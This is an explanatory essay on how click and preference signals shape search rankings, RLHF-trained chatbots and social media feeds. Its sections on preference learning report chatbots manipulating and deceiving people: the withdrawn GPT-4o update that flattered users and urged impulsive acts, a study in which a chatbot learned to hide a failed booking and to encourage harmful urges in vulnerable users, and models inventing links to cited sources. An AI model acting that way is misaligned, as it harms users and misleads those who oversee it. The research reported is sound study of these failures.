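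Publishers have exploited signals other than clicks. Content farms took advantage of an earlier Google signal that judged a page partly by how many others linked to it, according to the notes of the call with Nayak, a trial exhibit that the US Department of Justice published. Rezk and colleagues cite research showing that inserting keywords into a document can inflate its relevance score from MonoT5, a newer ranking model.

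There is less public evidence about faked clicks. In principle, someone could use software or paid workers to search for a query, click on a chosen page and stay there long enough to appear satisfied. Nayak's remark that clicks are easily manipulated suggests the risk is real, but the notes contain no information on how often people try this or succeed.

Nayak also described how Google had to correct its ranking for "did the Holocaust occur" after press reports revealed that the top result was a page by a Holocaust denier. According to the notes, Google "innovated so that reliable, quality results appear first". Nayak added that search engines need to treat diversity of results differently for this query than for one such as "Michael Jordan", where results about several people with the same name may be helpful.

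The notes don't attribute the denier's high ranking to clicks. Curiosity or outrage might have attracted some clicks, but the wording of the query could be enough to explain the ranking. Historians rarely write pages that ask whether the Holocaust happened, while deniers often do, so this may have been a data void of the kind Aslett and colleagues describe. In that case, removing clicks from the ranking would not have fixed the problem. The example shows that a leading search engine placed a harmful falsehood first and that its engineers could change this once they knew about it.

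### The untested link

No public study appears to have isolated the effect of click-trained ranking on harm at a working search engine. White and Hassan came close by linking particular ranking signals to biased results, but their study was observational, so it couldn't show what users would have believed if the engine had not used those signals.

Google's retraining experiment for the antitrust trial changed the training data, but it compared only raters' scores, which don't measure what users believed or did.

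A direct test would randomly assign users to one of two versions of the same engine, one trained with clicks and one without. Researchers would then ask both groups factual questions about what they had searched for, and perhaps contact them again weeks later. For health queries, they could compare the answers with Cochrane reviews, as Hashavit and colleagues did.

The Waterloo experiment by Pogacar and colleagues suggests roughly how large an effect such a test might find. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points when the number of correct results increased from two to eight, or about 7 points per result. If training on clicks replaced one accurate page in the top ten with a misleading one, and each page had the same effect, accuracy on that query would fall by about 7 points. The average effect across all health queries would be smaller if training on clicks changed the results for only some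 of them. Average accuracy could even rise, because clicks also help an engine find pages that answer people's questions.

If about half of users answer correctly and the true difference between the two versions is 2 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 10,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Google or Bing could easily collect that many, but a university team would need a search company's cooperation to change the ranking.

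## Preference learning in AI systems that answer queries

Comparing two rankings is informative only if people read the results, and many Google users now first read an answer that a language model writes from pages the search engine has found. Someone with the sinus query may read that answer and never open the forum, the pharmacy or the health service's page.

### From a list of links to a written answer

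Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries at the top of the results page, in 2024. In March 2025 it launched AI Mode, which lets users converse with the search engine, as an experiment for paying subscribers. Google opened it to everyone in the United States on 20 May 2025, according to PPC Land. On 19 May 2026, Google announced that users could ask a follow-up question in an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. It also rebuilt the search box to handle longer questions, images and files. Although ordinary results remain available, Google's *A new era for AI Search* reports that AI Mode has more than one billion users a month.

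Written answers leave less evidence of what users prefer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited some evidence that features such as AI Overviews reduce clicks on ordinary links. However, according to an exhibit the court quoted, a page linked from an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary link for the same query. Both can be true if the few pages linked from the overview gain clicks and the rest lose them.

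Some queries no longer come directly from a person. Google's *AI in Search* describes "query fan-out", in which AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and sends many queries at once. If nobody reads the results of those queries, no clicks show which page a person would have preferred. Layouts have also become less predictable. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) announced visual layouts and interactive tools tailored to individual queries. Position bias is easier to correct when the same result appears in several known positions, but a custom layout may have no fixed positions.

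The user's next message gives some evidence of whether the answer helped, but it is often ambiguous. Someone who replies "which antibiotic works fastest?" may have found the first answer helpful or missed its main point.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's AI Overviews had increased user satisfaction and raised the number of queries in the United States by 1.5% to 2%. The rise in queries alone is weak evidence that people like AI Overviews, because queries also rose in Bing's broken experiment. The rise in satisfaction is more direct evidence, but it does not show whether the answers are right.

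### Where search data enters the answer

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use smaller, more specialised datasets to teach it particular tasks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not pre-train its Gemini models on clicks and queries. Google had considered this but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost.

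The evidence on post-training was less clear. Google's search team adapts Gemini for Search, and one of its models, MAGIT, helps produce AI Overviews in the right format. Google trains MAGIT on "Search data", but the court noted that the government never explained what kind of data Google used, how much it used or how much the data mattered.

User behaviour more clearly influences the answer through the choice of sources. Gemini can retrieve web pages before it writes and base its answer on them, a process called grounding. Google does this with FastSearch, which uses signals from RankEmbed to produce a short, ranked list. FastSearch is quicker than Google's full search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower quality.

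Google trains RankEmbed partly on search logs, so earlier users' behaviour helps determine which pages Gemini reads. If the pharmacy's page ranks well enough to be among them, Gemini may repeat the page's claim about quick relief. The user would then see the claim without the order form that might have made them suspicious.

The government also failed to prove that Google's larger stock of user data made its AI answers better than its competitors'. Its expert reasoned that a better search index should lead to better answers, but he gave no opinion on whether Google's AI products were superior. The court found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy, which helps explain why the court left AI training data out of its data-sharing order. These findings rest on the evidence at the 2025 hearing, so they don't show that user data is useless for writing answers.

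### RankNet's loss in a chatbot

Developers can also use preference pairs to train the model that writes the answer. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes two responses to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

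If a person prefers response A to response B, and the reward model scores them r(A) and r(B), the standard loss for the pair is

Loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is RankNet's loss, with responses in place of pages and a prompt in place of the query. As in search, the model learns how often people preferred each response but not why.

Suppose one response to the sinus question explains that antibiotics are probably unnecessary, and another praises the user for acting early and recommends asking for antibiotics. If 60 of 100 people prefer the second response, its reward ends up 0.405 higher than the first one's, as the pharmacy's score did in the earlier example.

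A system can generate several responses, rank them with the reward model, and show only the top one. Suppose one response in ten is flattering and the reward model always scores flattering responses above the others. If the system generates 16 responses to each query, the user will see a flattering answer 81% of the time instead of 10%, because that is how often at least one of the 16 is flattering.

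In RLHF, developers change the chatbot itself. A typical training objective is

Average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much this training has changed the chatbot's choice of responses, and β determines how heavily that change is penalised. With KL divergence, the usual measure of distance, the ideal solution multiplies the original odds of one response over another by e^(difference in reward / β).

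The table shows the result if the chatbot originally gave the two sinus responses equally often and 60% of people preferred the flattering one.

| β | Odds of the flattering response | Share of flattering responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a small β, a modest majority among the people comparing responses determines what nearly every user receives. A search engine also turns a small majority into a fixed order, but it usually still shows the less popular page, whereas a chatbot normally shows only one response.

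### Where the analogy stops

A ranking function can only reorder existing pages. It can move the pharmacy's page up, but it can't make the health service's page more reassuring. Publishers can rewrite their pages to suit the ranking, though they have to guess what raises a page's rank. Training a chatbot directly changes the text it writes, using the reward model's score as a guide.

Errors in the reward model become more dangerous as training changes the chatbot's style. The chatbot can produce responses unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's scores for them may be badly wrong, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

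The source of the preferences matters too. Developers usually pay people to compare responses, and can instruct them to check facts and mark down flattery. These raters must guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, as assessors do in search. Users who rate answers to their own prompts know what they wanted, but they may reward an answer because it agrees with them.

According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), user feedback appeals to developers because it is free, supports their commercial aims and could help them personalise responses. RankNet's loss needs a pair of responses to the same prompt, but user feedback is usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on just one. Developers can instead use methods designed for single ratings, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO).

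Single ratings are also more prone to biases that comparing two answers would cancel out. For example, someone who asks whether a serious illness is curable may give the best possible answer a thumbs-down because the news is bad.

### What users reward in answers with sources

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) invited people to put questions to chatbots that could search the web. Each user saw responses from two anonymous models side by side, in random order, and could vote for one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries, covering 13 models.

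The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, the same kind of model that RankNet uses for pages. To find which features went with winning, they included differences between the two responses in the model, such as the difference in how many sources each cited. A positive coefficient in the table means that responses with more of that feature tended to win. The figures come from several separate analyses.

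| Feature of the response | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| More citations that supported the claim | 0.29 |
| More citations that were irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Citing technology sites | 0.073 |
| Citing social media | 0.057 |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 |

Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones. On a normalised scale, a one-unit advantage in either kind corresponds to about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal response. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

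This is probably because people can see at a glance that a response has citations but have to open the pages to check them. A chatbot trained on these votes could therefore get a higher reward by adding links that don't support its claims. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected irrelevant citations, they found that some models invented connections to the source or made claims that differed subtly from it.

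The result is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. A language model checked whether each citation supported its claim, but only for about 800 conversations. The analysis is also correlational, so users may have liked something else about the responses with many citations. The researchers give reasonable explanations for the negative Wikipedia figure. Its articles are often long and broad, and they may be a poor source for recent events.

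The votes also partly reflected the substance of the answers. Three experts agreed with the users on 68% of 100 sampled comparisons, excluding ties, where random voting would give 50%. In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search and hid the citations. Users still preferred the version with search for factual questions, so citations alone can't explain that preference.

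### When people prefer flattery

Users may also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 leading models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception, illegal acts or other harms.

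The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a personal conflict or to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than the others, according to the study's 2025 preprint. They also trusted the chatbot's ability and integrity more.

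Fortune (2026) reported that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses as about equally objective, so they did not seem to notice the difference. According to The Decoder, neither a neutral tone nor telling participants that the response came from an AI reduced the effect.

Given these findings, training a chatbot on users' ratings of personal advice is risky. If a user decides not to apologise, the friend who was owed the apology can't rate the response. But the experiments measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, so they don't show how many relationships suffered. They also concerned personal conflicts, and people may react differently to flattery when they want a fact.

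### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

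OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training the company's models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that they can favour agreeable responses.

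OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a balanced response 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering response 0.3 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the balanced response ahead by 0.2, but adding both puts the flattering response ahead by 0.1.

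OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results generally looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Since OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs ratings, good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that it had become more helpful.

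OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

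This resembles Bing's decision to track return visits and has the same weakness. It should reveal flattery that users come to regret, but probably not flattery they continue to believe.

The episode is unusually direct evidence that user feedback can contribute to worse behaviour in a widely used product. But it isn't a controlled test of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for a version that differed only in this signal.

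### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated user feedback by making it the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers used KTO to make highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely, then collected new conversations.

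They tested four situations in which users might reward a harmful response:

| Situation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encouragement | Encourage the user |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | No mention of the error | Claim success or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
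| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also appeared when only a small minority of users rewarded it. In one version of the first situation, the background text implied that some users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

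A simplified calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 98% of users rate sound advice +1 and encouragement −1, and the other 2% do the reverse.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | −0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 1.00 |

The third strategy adds only 0.04 to the average but still gets the highest reward. A search ranking that pools everyone's clicks offers some protection against this, because 2% of users usually can't change the order for everyone else. A chatbot can respond to what each person writes about themselves, so the majority's good judgment doesn't protect the minority.

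The researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful behaviour to be rewarded, and they acknowledge that the third one is unrealistic. Commercial developers also combine user feedback with other rewards, as OpenAI did. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can learn to target vulnerable users if some of them reward harmful responses, but not how many real users would do so or how often a commercial chatbot behaves this way.

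Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped somewhat, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. Adding standard safety examples throughout training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on those scores could have wrongly concluded that the problem was under control.

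## Ranking on signals other than engagement

After the data was filtered and safety examples were added, user ratings were still the chatbot's reward. Developers can also change the reward itself or, in a ranking function, the quantity that determines the score. Researchers have tested this mostly on social media feeds, where users don't enter a query to say what they want. Their findings apply best to searches that match many relevant pages differing in tone or accuracy, such as those about news and health, and have little bearing on a search for a pharmacy's opening hours.

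### What Twitter's ranking selected

In early 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked each user's main timeline by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets this ranking selected with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks that February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised timelines and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed.

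Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions, their own feelings, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also reported whether it was hostile to an opposing political group and how it made them feel about their own opponents. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one.

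| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to an opposing group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the engagement timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% were hostile, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline.

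Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Both timelines draw on, or are at least measured against, accounts the user follows, so following angry people doesn't fully explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement timeline. However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own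 side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced this hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side. The result is promising, but the simulation drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study measured their reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude.

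A search engine would face a similar problem if it ranked by what users say they want. Someone who believes a treatment works may sincerely ask for more pages that support this view, and the earlier studies of health searches suggest that many people hold such beliefs.

### Replies and users' values

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain how a feed can drift from what its users want even when most of their engagement is friendly. The researchers collected data in September and October 2024 and compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' values, using a standard psychological list of 19 values, including tolerance, tradition and achievement. The study was observational, so the researchers didn't assign anyone to a different ranking.

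Posts from accounts people followed generally reflected their values, but the posts X's algorithm was most likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the algorithm favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for people and protecting nature. The conflict was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans.

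The researchers traced this to replies. People mostly liked posts that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that clashed with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. A user who argued with an infuriating post would then see more posts like it.

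In response, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that X had once favoured replies and said that angry replies had caused people to see more such content. He said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the study describes a ranking that X has already changed, but 404 Media's report contains no data that would let outsiders check the improvement.

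Web search has no equivalent of an angry reply, but its engineers also have to decide how much weight to give rare signals, such as a very long visit or a follow-up query. They would need evidence that such a signal usually means the user was helped before giving it more weight than an ordinary click.

Random assignment provides better evidence of how a ranking affects its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. According to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), the experiment involved nearly 5,000 people, and the effects persisted after users returned to the chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political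 effect from switching the algorithm off. Such tests can miss an effect that occurred when users first encountered the algorithm if their opinions don't change back once it is off.

### Field experiments with other rankings

A chronological feed is a useful comparison, but it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. William Brady and colleagues designed an alternative they call "diversified extremity", which reduces the influence of the most extreme and active accounts. They tested it on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company to change anything.

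For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 2,000 American Bluesky users were randomly assigned one of three feeds: an engagement ranking modelled on those of the large platforms, a chronological feed or the new ranking. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The new ranking showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

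Users of the engagement feed overestimated the hostility between parties in their network, but the three groups posted, liked and shared in much the same way. In this experiment, the feeds affected what people saw and believed about others more than how they behaved. Bluesky's users lean left, and two months may be too short for changes in behaviour to appear.

The two public descriptions of the method differ on how it worked. Northwestern's release states that the ranking made toxic posts less likely and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) states that it did not moderate content and only reduced the prominence of the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. If the ranking used a toxicity score, the researchers partly built in the less toxic feed. If it didn't, the result is more surprising, because limiting a few accounts was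 enough to make the feed less toxic.

The second version would be easier to apply to search because it doesn't require judging content. An engine can count each person's clicks on a result only once, or limit how much any one user contributes to the training pairs. This would also make clicks harder to fake, since a manipulator would need more accounts. It would not help with the pharmacy's page, because its clicks come from many ordinary people.

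The largest test of alternatives, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. It used a browser extension to change the feeds of consenting Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Of 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one.

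| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' voters to value | Not significant |
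| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States. The effect is small and only just significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the ten outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result this strong. But all five estimates point in the same direction, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a reduction of about 2 points after ten days, using a similar method on X.

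The effect on engagement varied by platform. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. In the earlier experiment on X, people with less hostile feeds spent less time there and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. So a less divisive ranking may raise or lower engagement.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences under the alternative rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the difference, perhaps because they replaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. Add News was one of the two rankings that measurably reduced polarisation, but a platform that judged it by a satisfaction survey might have cancelled it.

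None of the rankings, including Add News, significantly improved people's knowledge of the news, which may be the most useful finding for search. Inserting credible sources into a feed is easier than getting people to learn from them. Searchers might learn more because they have asked a question and want an answer, but the experiment can't show that.

### Adding predicted survey answers

The simplest change to an engagement-based objective is to add another term:

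Score = E + λS

E is the predicted engagement with a result, and S is the predicted probability that the user would answer "yes" if asked whether the result helped. A model estimates S from the responses of the few people who answer surveys. The weight λ determines how much predicted engagement the platform will give up for a higher S.

The numbers below are invented for the three sinus pages.

| Page | E | S | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 2 |
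|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Online pharmacy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Health service | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The survey term corrects the ranking of the forum, where people spend a long time without getting much help. Once λ exceeds 1, the health service ranks above the forum. But no positive λ can move the health service above the pharmacy, because the pharmacy scores higher on both engagement and reported satisfaction.

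The platform chooses λ and writes the survey question, and the wording may matter as much as λ. "Did you enjoy this?" would favour different pages from "Was this worth your time?" Publishers can adapt by telling readers what they want to hear. They can also try to make unhappy readers less likely to answer, for example by sending them to another page before the survey appears.

Platforms have used surveys and other non-engagement signals for years, but they publish little about the results. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues summarised a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024; revised journal version 2025). They concluded that ranking by engagement helps platforms keep users, and that adding measures of quality and answers to surveys about individual items can help them keep more.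 They also warned of sparse data, uneven data quality and complicated trade-offs.

This is valuable evidence because outsiders rarely see platforms' experiments. But it comes from people who worked on these systems and agreed on what to publish, so they may have underreported failures. Better retention makes the change commercially attractive but doesn't prove that users are better informed.

Asking about individual items is also limited because people can rate only a tiny share of what they see. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, instead asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary user. The participants rated their feeds as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and their feeds contained more reliable sources. But the researchers had selected people whose behaviour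 differed from their stated preferences, and people may choose more responsibly for someone else than for themselves.

### Inferring value from several signals

A click, a like and a reply can each mean approval or disapproval. Engineers can treat value as a hidden quantity and estimate how each signal relates to it, instead of choosing the signals' weights by hand. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, by Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), which uses passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with users' stated preferences and helps to predict them.

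Such a model needs an anchor, a signal whose meaning engineers are prepared to trust. One candidate is a button marked "show me less of this". Suppose people press it only on posts they don't value, and the posts they press it on are typical of all such posts. The rates of liking and replying on those posts then show how people behave towards content they don't value. If engineers also know what share of all posts is unvalued, they can work out the rate for valued posts:

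P(like | valued) = [P(like) − P(unvalued) × P(like | unvalued)] / P(valued)

In this invented example, 40% of posts are unvalued.

| Signal | Rate on all posts | Rate on unvalued posts | Implied rate on valued posts | Effect on the odds of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 4% | 30.7% | Multiplied by 7.7 |
| Reply | 5% | 8% | 3.0% | Multiplied by 0.38 |

In this model, the probability that a post is valued is 60% before any signal. A like raises it to 92%, while a reply, considered by itself, lowers it to 36%. An engagement ranking would instead count the reply in the post's favour, as X apparently did.

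The answer depends heavily on the anchor. Few people use such buttons, and those who do may be angrier or more experienced than everyone else. An organised group could also press the button on posts it wants to suppress. The weights also depend on the engineers' estimate of the share of unvalued posts. With an estimate of 20% instead of 40%, a reply would still count against a post, but it would multiply the odds by 0.53 instead of 0.38.

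A search engine could use a survey answer or a thumbs-down as its anchor. The method might then learn that a long visit to the sinus forum often signals frustration. But customers who believe the pharmacy's claim won't give its page a thumbs-down, and some readers of the health service's page may give it one because they wanted a prescription. The model would treat both reactions as reliable evidence of value.

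### Scoring content against users' values

Another approach asks people about their general values and not about particular results. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use the same 19 values as the study of X. A language model gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1, meaning "show me less", to 1, meaning "show me more". The post's score is

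Score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where w is the user's weight for a value and v is how strongly the post expresses it. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for everything else gets a score of 6 from someone who gives caring a weight of 1, and −6 from someone who gives it −1. The ranking uses no engagement figures of its own, although in the experiments the posts came from X's "For You" feed, so X's algorithm had already selected them for engagement.

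In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their feed side by side and tried to identify the one that reflected a value they held strongly. They chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely between values, with participants choosing correctly every time for protecting nature but only 47.1% of the time for avoiding upsetting other people.

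In the second experiment, users set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time when they used one value and 61.5% when they used several. The order of posts was almost unrelated to X's own (average Kendall's tau 0.06). Such a large change would probably affect engagement, but these experiments did not measure how long people would use the feeds or whether they would be better off.

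Letting users set the weights avoids having a company or government decide which values to promote. But few people may bother to adjust 19 sliders, which would leave most with the default settings. Posters could also add the language of caring or tradition to content that has little to do with either. A feed that follows users' values too closely may become an echo chamber, a risk that Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media. The researchers suggested in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms could also promote posts expressing values that people on different sides share.

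The approach is less suited to search, because many queries have answers that don't depend on anyone's values. A user who gives caring a high weight might see the sinus forum first because its members comfort one another, even though that weight has no bearing on whether antibiotics help.

### A quality floor

Engineers can include a measure of accuracy or quality in the score, but a weighted sum still lets popularity make up for poor quality. Suppose the quality scores are 0.5 for the forum, 0.2 for the pharmacy and 0.9 for the health service. Adding these to the earlier scores gives 1.7, 2.3 and 2.4, so the health service comes first. If the pharmacy then writes a more tempting title and raises its engagement from 0.5 to 0.7, its total rises to 2.5 and it returns to the top.

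A quality floor prevents this. The engine ranks by E + λS as before, but only among pages whose quality q is at least some minimum τ:

Rank by E + λS, subject to q ≥ τ

A minimum of 0.4 excludes the pharmacy's page, however many people click on it. The health service then ranks first and the forum second. Of the methods described here, only this one puts the most useful sinus page first even if users really prefer a worse one.

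Setting a minimum quality score for search results gives someone the authority to decide what quality means. Google calculates its page-quality score for whole sites, but a good site can publish a wrong page, and a new or small site can publish a right one before it has a reputation. For medical questions, engineers can consult systematic reviews of clinical trials. On disputed political questions there may be no comparable authority, and a minimum score could remove minority views along with falsehoods.

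Publishers can imitate whatever the measure rewards, for instance by adding references that don't support their claims. A floor may also exclude every result. If every page about an invented syndrome presents it as real, the engine must either return no results or show a poor one with a warning. For broader queries, it could apply the floor only to the first few positions, so that people who want the excluded pages can still find them lower down.

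Showing users a quality score is a milder option than ranking by it. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had people choose between comments shown either with popularity scores alone or with an added language-model score for constructiveness. Participants chose the more constructive comment 68.5% of the time when they saw both scores, compared with 50.9% when they saw only popularity. The experiment tested labels rather than rankings, and the added score measured only constructiveness. A label might have less effect on searchers who have firm beliefs about the answer.

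The engagement lost to a floor depends on how many popular pages fall below it. For the sinus query, the floor removes the pharmacy page, which has a predicted engagement of 0.5. For most everyday queries, the top results would probably be above the floor, so nothing would change.

### Waiting for delayed outcomes

A ranking can also give credit for what happens after the visit:

Score = immediate engagement + γ × expected later benefit

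Here γ is the weight on the delayed outcome, usually whether the user comes back. Milli and colleagues cite a method by Agarwal and co-authors (2024) that models when people return to a platform and uses this to estimate whether its recommendations matched their reflective preferences. Bing chose sessions per user as its main metric for similar reasons.

The first difficulty is determining which results influenced a person's decision to return. A person may see hundreds of results in a month, and most of them will not affect that decision. The second is the amount of data required. Suppose 62% of the people who open one page use the engine again within a month, compared with 60% for another page. Engineers would need about 9,300 visitors to each page for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they could use this method only for common queries or for groups of similar pages.

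Waiting to see whether users return also slows down every experiment. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. A company can also raise its return rate through notifications or by becoming the default search engine on people's phones, neither of which improves the results.

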